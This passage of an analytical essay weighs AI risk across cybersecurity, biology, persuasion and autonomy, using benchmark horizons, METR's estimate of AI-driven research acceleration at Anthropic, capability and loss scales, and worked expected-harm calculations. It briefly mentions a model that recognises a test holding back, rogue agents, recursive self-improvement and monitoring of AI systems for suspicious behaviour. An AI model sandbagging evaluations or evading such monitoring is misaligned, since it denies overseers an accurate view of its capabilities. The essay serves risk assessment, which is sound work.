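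A bigger doubt is whether the horizons carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly and the gap is widening.

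Some of METR's tests support this doubt. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most effectively on work that a computer can check, but much of what a rogue agent or an automated researcher would need to do, such as choosing a research direction, is hard to check. Models are improving at these tasks too, though from a lower level.

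### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated research that can be reached in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

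The pace matters because AI can transform research before it replaces researchers. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking this possibility in an earlier risk report.

METR staff then spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed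 that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Whether the acceleration looks like a step or a ramp depends on which models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. With Anthropic's internal models included, the data show a faster trend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

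Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view.

AI capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms, and faster researchers improve only the algorithms. If each had supplied half of the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the supply of computing power grows as before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour.

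Cotra estimates that researchers would initially need to work four to nine times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. The figure rises to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times the labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the amount of code is a poor measure of the progress it brings.

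### A threshold that no single model has met

Zinner recounts how Anthropic changed its public position on the threshold. On October 26, in its filing to sell shares to the public, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. On November 10 Anthropic amended the share filing again. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed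 from current models.

Zinner notes that both statements can be true. The pace of progress is measured across a series of models. Suppose a developer's top score on some capability scale used to rise 10 points a year, and the developer now releases a model every three months that scores 5 points higher than the last. Each release is a modest improvement, and none of the models could replace a research team. But the scores now rise 20 points a year, so the developer has doubled its pace.

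Anthropic's policy moves the crossing earlier again, because the threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. This is reasonable because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them would act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

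The dispute over the July 2026 models shows how imprecise the threshold of 2 is in practice. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, reading METR's later assessment, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

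This threshold has no fixed place on a curve of risk against the best model's capability. An analyst has to treat it as a range of dates, roughly July to November 2026 for Anthropic, and then find out how capable the company's best models were during that period, including unreleased ones.

The danger at the policy threshold is that people will lose track of how AI is changing AI, though meeting the threshold does not show that severe harm has become likely. In its filing, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility" into some of its own processes. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems.

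AI agents can already do limited damage without human direction, but they have not been shown to cause severe harm that people could not contain. Research acceleration increases gradually, and by late 2026 Anthropic's research was probably moving at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Why autonomy brings the other thresholds closer

Autonomy is both a source of harm and a reason for models to reach the other thresholds sooner, because a model that is better at AI research can help improve its successors in every domain. By contrast, a model that gives better help with virology does not make the next model better at hacking.

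In the invented example below, the danger thresholds of four domains are one year apart at the old pace of progress. The table gives the months until models reach each one.

| Pace of progress | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C | Domain D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| Twice the old pace | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Twice the old pace, doubling again after each threshold | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |

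In the bottom row, models pass the last two thresholds about three weeks apart. The thresholds are at the same capability levels in every row, but here people have much less time to repair software, introduce DNA screening or finish a safety study. At twice the pace, a laboratory trial as long as Active Site's would finish twice as far behind the newest models. Defences would also have had less time to improve before each new model arrived, so some danger thresholds could lie at lower capability levels than at the old pace. This complicates simply adding the domains together.

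It is uncertain whether the acceleration will compound as in the bottom row. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as showing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

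There are also reasons to expect less. Easy discoveries run out, and working faster does not by itself give researchers the computing power they need for experiments. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

Even without compounding, forecasts based on the old pace now give dates that are too late. A threshold that was a year away at the old pace would arrive in about six months at Anthropic's estimated speed, and in just under nine months at 1.4 times the old pace, which is the speed METR found when it included all developers.

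## Putting the domains on one capability scale and one harm scale

The evidence on the four domains includes a virology score, a count of completed hacking steps, a shift in political attitudes and a doubling in the pace of research. Analysts can't add these together until they convert them to common units. An aggregate risk curve needs every danger threshold on one horizontal axis, capability, and all the damage on one vertical axis, harm. Analysts have two good candidates for the capability scale, but the options for the harm scale are much worse.

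### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark cannot serve as the capability scale because models eventually score near its maximum, and it then stops tracking progress. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, is a typical case. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly.

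The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* trace the approach to a paper by Ho and colleagues. Each model gets one unknown number, its capability (C). Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty (D) and a slope (a), which describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is:

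score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The invented example below uses a slope of 0.1 for three benchmarks.

| Model's capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 110) | Medium benchmark (140) | Hard benchmark (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 27% | 5% |
| 140 | 95% | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 99% | 88% | 50% |

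In practice, the analyst starts with the scores and uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. Not every model has to take every test. For example, if a new model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 27%, its capability is 150, and it should score about 73% on the medium one.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's units, so Epoch AI fixes two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Celsius scale was fixed in the same way, using the freezing and boiling points of water.

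The scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 128.3, with a confidence interval from 117.9 to 130.6. Anthropic also runs its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, as the companion notes *Epoch AI* explain. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 145 on Anthropic's version and 149.9 on the public one. Comparing a danger threshold from one version with a model's score from the other could therefore introduce an error of several points.

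### What pretraining loss measures

The other candidate is loss, also called log-perplexity, which requires no benchmarks. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

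In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that this simple process of prediction is the source of the intelligence that other techniques harness. To support a common measure, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, although the figures help its competitors. 杨 (2026) lists the main milestones in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began solving long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

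With natural logarithms, these losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and a model at 0.76 about 47%. These differences look small compared with the changes in what the models could do. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low it can go, and that close to this floor a tiny improvement could bring a large gain in intelligence. Equal reductions in loss may therefore not bring equal gains in capability.

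The loss also does not indicate in advance where a danger threshold lies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days after OpenAI published them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

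Going from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki singles out would take four and a half to just over six months at the new rate, compared with roughly three years at the old one. A curve drawn against loss would look the same at both rates, even though the new rate would leave much less time to prepare defences.

A fairly ordinary explanation for the break is that part of the drop may come from OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If this explanation is right, the rate should ease once OpenAI has caught up. gw treats it as the default explanation, not as an established fact, and I agree.

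The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the sample of test data is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Critics also worry that newer models train on more code, which would raise their scores on a test made of code.

Kaplan answered OpenAI in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve, in which loss also falls over time. The two companies' numbers should not be plotted on one chart because, as Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 25%. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50%, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted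 the word no better. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, provided both companies use the same test text.

### Where the two scales disagree

Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's earlier data put the gap at 17 to 18 points instead of 22. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer rewards it for good results. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of that stage.

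The choice of capability axis can change the shape of the risk curve. Suppose a danger threshold lies at 140 on the index, about halfway between the two models. A chart against the index shows that gap, but on a chart against loss both models occupy the same point, so all the harm appears to arrive in a vertical jump.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in index scores. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens the complaint about OpenAI's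 code sample. Ivanov doubts that this ratio would be exactly the same for the leading closed models.

The date of the acceleration also depends on the scale, even for a single company. On the Epoch index, the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the writer still adds to, traces that break to OpenAI alone and finds a similar doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement only in late 2025. But OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then shifted sharply in early 2026.

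The recent break shows up in OpenAI's loss but not in the index, and METR's researchers suggest this is because models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note proposing it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

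The index is the better horizontal axis for a risk curve because people misuse finished models, and loss describes a model before its later training. Loss is more useful as an early warning because the developer knows it before that training begins.

### Whether one number can stand for four domains

A single capability score relies on models having a general factor, an overall ability that raises their performance at nearly everything. If models' hacking and virology skills improved independently, the score could still rank models by their average ability, but it could not locate a threshold in either domain.

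The table sets index scores beside results from biology and cybersecurity, most of which Anterola and colleagues collected. The virology scores are approximate.

| Model | Public Epoch index | Anthropic's version | Virology Capabilities Test | Average steps in simulated attack, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | – | 30% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143 | – | 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 145 | 38% | 11 |
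| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 41% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 152 | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 52% | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 161 | – | 22 |

Models with higher index scores generally do better in both domains, as a general factor would predict. But newer models are also better, and any two abilities that improve over time will appear related. Comparing models of about the same strength is a fairer test, and the relationship is weaker among them. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test, higher than Claude Opus 4.5, although o3's public index score is about three points lower.

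Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's index rose by seven points and progress through the simulated attack rose from 11 steps to 16. But in Anthropic's trials of biological uplift, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and made more critical errors. The trials were small, so the dip could be noise, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. Skills within a domain can also advance at different rates. In cybersecurity, an outside analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks, but its lead at finding flaws was less clear.

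Seven months of progress is a useful measure of how uneven a model's skills can be. The best scores on the Epoch index rise by about 16.6 points a year, so seven months is nearly 10 points, half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A threshold placed on the index using a model's general score could easily be off by that much for a particular skill.

Persuasion follows the general factor even more loosely, because special training can make a model much more persuasive without improving its general capability. Research skill falls somewhere in between. Models do best on work that a computer can check, so their general scores probably overstate how close they are to running a research programme.

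An index score is therefore good enough to put the domains roughly in order. Each threshold needs its own margin of error, wider for persuasion than for cybersecurity.

### Expected harm in cybersecurity

The basic calculation for the vertical axis is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues apply it to each type of attack separately and add the results. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's figure of $16.6 billion for 2024 is far lower because it covers only losses that people reported to the FBI.

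They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview leads to some additional attempts, and they assign those attempts a chance of success. The table lists five of the ten types.

| Type of attack | Added attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
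| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Unknown flaws used against hardened organisations | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |

The ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year. Almost three-quarters of that comes from common crime by attackers in the two least skilled tiers.

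The researchers say that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the attack numbers so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion. The added harm would fall to $13.6 billion if the true baseline were $100 billion, and would double if the baseline were $1 trillion. The 60% for ransomware comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten runs on the simulated network. Multiplying separate estimates for each phase of such an attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much, and the researchers don't resolve the difference.

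Another assumption probably makes the total too low: the calculation counts only additional attacks, so existing criminals succeed no more often than before. If AI also raised their success rates to those the model assigns to newcomers in the three lower tiers, their 80 million phishing attempts would succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, adding $16 billion. The same change across all the affected types would add about $97 billion and bring the total to around $164 billion.

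Defensive AI would lower the total harm, but the main figure does not include this effect. If it stopped half of the added harm from common crime, the total would drop to $43.1 billion.

The calibration is also of little use for showing how harm grows with capability. Only the estimates for ransomware and data theft at large companies, two of the ten types, depend on results on the simulated network. The estimate is $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack and $55.9 billion for one at the level of GPT-5.5. The rise from there to $67.9 billion is a small part of the curve, and the first $49.9 billion must have built up among weaker models. To draw the lower part of the curve, an analyst would need to know how much phishing and fraud each earlier generation added.

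### The factor for release conditions

How much harm a model does depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access. For restricted access, they calculate the factor by multiplying the share of attackers who can get in, how much of the model's capability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. They then add an amount for leaks.

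| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added cyber harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted access varies with the attacker. The researchers assume that common criminals will rarely pass the identity checks, while a state's hackers can pose as legitimate customers. They therefore estimate that vetting blocks 99.9% of the exposure to common criminals and 91% of the exposure to state hackers. Both figures are guesses that nobody has measured, though an audit could test them.

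The same capability level can correspond to almost no added harm or to more than $100 billion a year, depending on how the model is released. Anyone drawing an aggregate risk curve therefore has to state the release conditions it assumes. Otherwise, the curve mixes models that anyone can download with models that never leave the company. It is safer to draw a separate curve for each set of release conditions.

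### Why biology and AI research get no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons but stopped before reaching a number. In cybersecurity, an analyst can correct each term against records of real attacks. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so nobody has observed the success rate of the full process, the casualties are hypothetical, and experts can supply only estimates that cannot be checked against real events.

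The researchers divide the process into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and their probabilities of success multiply as they do in a cyberattack. Suppose planning works half the time and the remaining stages together work once in 1,000 attempts. The whole process then succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, and a model that made planning perfect would only raise that to once in 1,000. Current models help most with the stages that depend on information, while physical work and practical skill still limit the overall chance of success.

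This is only partly reassuring, because some stages offer several routes and an attacker needs only one to work. A calculation that considers a single route therefore understates the risk. Laboratory automation could also turn some of the physical obstacles into problems that information can solve.

Biology lacks a test that covers the whole process, that several organisations have validated, and on which models have not already reached the top score. The simulated network meets these conditions better than any biology test. Leaving biology blank is defensible for researchers who want numbers that an auditor can check, but it is a poor choice for a risk curve because a blank counts as zero in the sum. An analyst has to use forecasts instead, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, and carry their very wide range into the total.

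Automated AI research has no historical precedent and no single route to harm, since faster progress makes every other risk worse. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress instead of damage. Their test is whether a developer's capability scores have risen, for at least three months, at least five times as fast as their earlier trend.

They tried it on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. Scores had risen from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so the rate had risen 2.7-fold, well short of fivefold.

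The factor of five in OpenAI's policy is closer to Anthropic's factor of two than it looks, because both add a year of progress beyond the usual amount. Doubling the pace for a year produces two years of progress, and five times the pace for three months produces 15 months. The rules differ in how quickly the extra year arrives. The test that Anterola and colleagues ran uses only scores, so it cannot establish that AI caused an acceleration, and it covers only past progress. Anthropic's rule also takes AI's contribution into account and covers expected as well as observed progress.

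A rate of progress describes how fast the world moves along the horizontal axis, so adding acceleration to the height of the curve would double-count harm that the other domains already include. For autonomy, only the damage from rogue AI systems belongs in the sum, and somebody has to estimate that damage.

### Severity weights from expert surveys

Where records are missing, analysts can ask experts for the weights. In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. MIT researchers have used this method to survey 272 experts on AI risks. It can cover all four domains at once, including persuasion, where nobody has counted the incidents or added up the damages.

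To turn such answers into severity weights, an analyst needs to know how much harm the experts meant each step on the scale to represent, not just their average rating. Suppose experts rate severity from 1 to 5 and give biology a 5 and persuasion a 3. If the ratings are used directly as weights, persuasion gets 38% of the combined weight of the two. But if each step stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, biology is 100 times as severe as persuasion, and persuasion's share is about 1%.

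Experts also have to rate severity separately from probability. If an expert lowers biology's severity rating because an attack seems unlikely to succeed, multiplying that rating by the chance of success counts the chance twice. Agreement after several rounds of rating is only weak evidence of accuracy, since experts may move towards the group's view. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as virologists' poor forecasts of the Active Site trial showed.

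### What deaths and dollars distort

Anterola and colleagues count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, so adding the two requires an exchange rate. California's law on frontier AI, which they use as a benchmark, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If the two thresholds are treated as equivalent, which the law's drafters may not have intended, each casualty counts as $20 million in damage.

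At this rate, biology's share of the total harm depends almost entirely on the size of the epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought that AI with the skill of top virologists would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points. The survey question covers both an epidemic that kills just over 100,000 people and one that kills 10 million. The first would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year, or $24 billion, which is about a quarter of the combined total with cybersecurity's $67.9 billion. The second would add $2.4 trillion, and biology would make up 97% of the total.

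The minimum size of event an analyst counts can distort the weights just as badly. Cyber harm consists mostly of small losses. Karnofsky's lower standard for a catastrophe was $10 billion. If an analyst counted only single attacks that large, the added cyber harm in the calculation above would fall from $67.9 billion a year to about $2.4 million. That would almost remove cybersecurity from the curve, although it is a major part when the analyst uses the annual total. Either measure is reasonable, but a curve that uses the annual total for cybersecurity and only catastrophes for biology compares different things.

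Even within cybersecurity, the dollar figure depends on what people include. The $500 billion baseline counts spending on defence, so harm would appear to rise when companies spend more to protect themselves. The baseline also leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

Deaths and dollars are both worse measures of harm for persuasion than for the other domains. A campaign that convinces millions of people that a fair election was stolen may kill no one and directly cost no more than a recount. But it damages an institution, and the effects may appear years later, when the government cannot collect taxes or hand over power peacefully. Counting deaths would give persuasion a weight close to zero, and counting dollars would mostly capture fraud, which the cyber total already includes. An analyst who adds a dollar value for damaged institutions is making a political judgment,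 and readers should be able to see it. The practical course is to draw the curve several times, with persuasion at zero, at a small share and at a quarter of the total, and check whether its shape changes.

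## Adding the domains into one curve

Once each domain has a danger threshold on the capability scale and a weight on the harm scale, adding them together takes one line of arithmetic, but the resulting curve is harder to interpret. It can rise smoothly because harm builds up gradually or because nobody knows where the jumps in harm are, and the two cases can't be told apart from the curve alone.

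### The sum with known thresholds

Let h_i be the yearly harm that domain i adds once models have passed its danger threshold, and let T_i be the capability level of that threshold. If analysts know all the thresholds, total harm at capability c is:

H(c) = the sum of h_i over every domain with T_i ≤ c

This is the staircase described earlier, with one step per domain. The rest of the calculations use the invented example below. Its harms total 100 units a year, so each domain's harm is also its severity weight in per cent. The capability levels are also invented and do not correspond to the Epoch index.

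| Domain | Central estimate of the threshold | Standard deviation | Harm once passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Biology | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Autonomy | 75 | 15 | 30 |

If every threshold lay at its central estimate, harm would be zero below level 40, then jump to 20 at level 40, 30 at level 50, 70 at level 60 and 100 at level 75.

The harm figures should include only what AI adds, as in the cyber estimates by Anterola and colleagues. Unlike harms, chances of success can't be added together. If an attacker can enter a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and each route works half the time independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 75%, not the 100% that adding them would give.

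### The sum with uncertain thresholds

Let F_i(c) be the probability that the threshold of domain i lies at or below capability c. At that capability, the domain contributes h_i with probability F_i(c) and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is h_i times F_i(c). Expected total harm is then:

E[H(c)] = the sum of h_i × F_i(c) over all domains

This holds even if the thresholds are related, because expected values always add. A relationship between them changes only how far the actual harm is likely to be from the expected harm.

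In the example, each threshold follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Level 60 is two standard deviations above the central estimate for cybersecurity, so there is about a 98% chance that models at that level have passed the cybersecurity threshold. The probability is 75% for persuasion, 50% for biology and 16% for autonomy. Multiplying each probability by the harm in its domain gives 19.5, 7.5, 20 and 4.8 units, or about 52 in total. The same calculation at other levels gives the following curve.

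| Capability | Cyber | Persuasion | Biology | Autonomy | Expected total | Staircase at the central estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 14 | 20 |
| 50 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 4.8 | 52 | 70 |
| 70 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 33.7 | 11.1 | 74 | 70 |
| 80 | 20.0 | 9.8 | 39.1 | 18.9 | 88 | 100 |

Expected harm starts to rise before the first step of the staircase and is still rising after the last. It rises smoothly, but not at a constant rate. Going from level 30 to level 40 adds about 10 units of expected harm, while going from level 50 to level 60 adds about 22.

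An analyst needs only two answers from an expert to get a normal distribution, such as the levels at which the expert thinks there is a 10% and a 90% chance that models have passed the threshold. For biology in the example, these would be about 47 and 73. The answers are the weak point of this method. Jackson and colleagues found that most work on catastrophic AI risk explores uncertainty through narrative and offers few methods for putting probabilities on scenarios.

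A domain may also have no threshold, which is plausible for persuasion. If an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that persuasion has one, F for persuasion never rises above 0.5, and the expected total levels off at 95 units instead of 100.

### What sets the width of the rise

The expected curve climbs over a wide range of capability because each threshold is uncertain and the central estimates are far apart. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, shows how much each of these two factors contributes.

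If we pick one of the 100 units of harm at random, the capability level at which it arrives has a mean of 59.5, which is the average of the four central estimates weighted by harm. The variance of that level is the weighted average of the variances within the domains, plus the weighted average of the squared distances between each central estimate and 59.5.

| Domain | Share of harm | Variance within the domain | Share × variance | Squared distance from 59.5 | Share × squared distance |
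|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 380 | 76 |
| Persuasion | 0.1 | 225 | 22.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Biology | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | 225 | 67.5 | 240 | 72 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 150 | | 157 |

The total variance is 307, which gives a standard deviation of about 17.5 levels. Uncertainty within the domains accounts for almost half of the variance, and the spread between them accounts for the rest. Autonomy alone accounts for 45%, because its threshold is both far from the average and poorly known. Biology does the most harm but adds little to the variance, because its central estimate is almost exactly at the average.

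Better measurement would therefore narrow the curve only modestly. If research halved all four standard deviations without moving the central estimates, the variance within domains would fall from 150 to 37.5, but the standard deviation of the whole rise would fall only from 17.5 to 14.

### When only the expectation is smooth

As in the earlier example with 80 units of harm, one hidden threshold can produce nearly the same expected curve as four. If crossing a single threshold caused all 100 units of harm, with a central estimate of 59.5 for the threshold and a standard deviation of 17.5, the expected-harm curve would stay within 1.5 units of the four-domain curve at every level.

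The difference appears when an analyst asks what could actually happen at a given level. At level 60, expected harm is about 52 units in both cases. With the single threshold, actual harm is either 0 or 100. With four thresholds whose errors are unrelated, the likeliest results are 30 and 70 units, each with a chance of 31%, depending on whether models have passed the biology threshold. The chance that actual harm is within 10 units of the expected 52 is only about 19%. (In biology, passing the threshold would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic at once, though an actual epidemic might not follow for years.)

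The variance can also show how much of the width would remain if we knew the true thresholds. In the four-domain example, again with unrelated errors, the steps of the true staircase would have an average variance of 265 out of the 307. The remaining 42 comes from uncertainty about where the staircase is located. With the single threshold, all 307 comes from uncertainty about location, and the true curve has no width. Anyone who publishes an expected-harm curve could include this split, which would make the curve much more informative.

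If the curve is smooth only because people don't know where the thresholds are, it also becomes less smooth as they learn. Suppose models reach level 60 and decisive tests show that they have not passed the biology threshold. The threshold must then lie above 60, and there is a 68% chance that models pass it by level 70. The next ten levels are therefore expected to add 27 units of biological harm, compared with 14 on the original curve. A company that kept using the old curve would underestimate the added risk from its next model by about half.

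### When the harm itself is smooth

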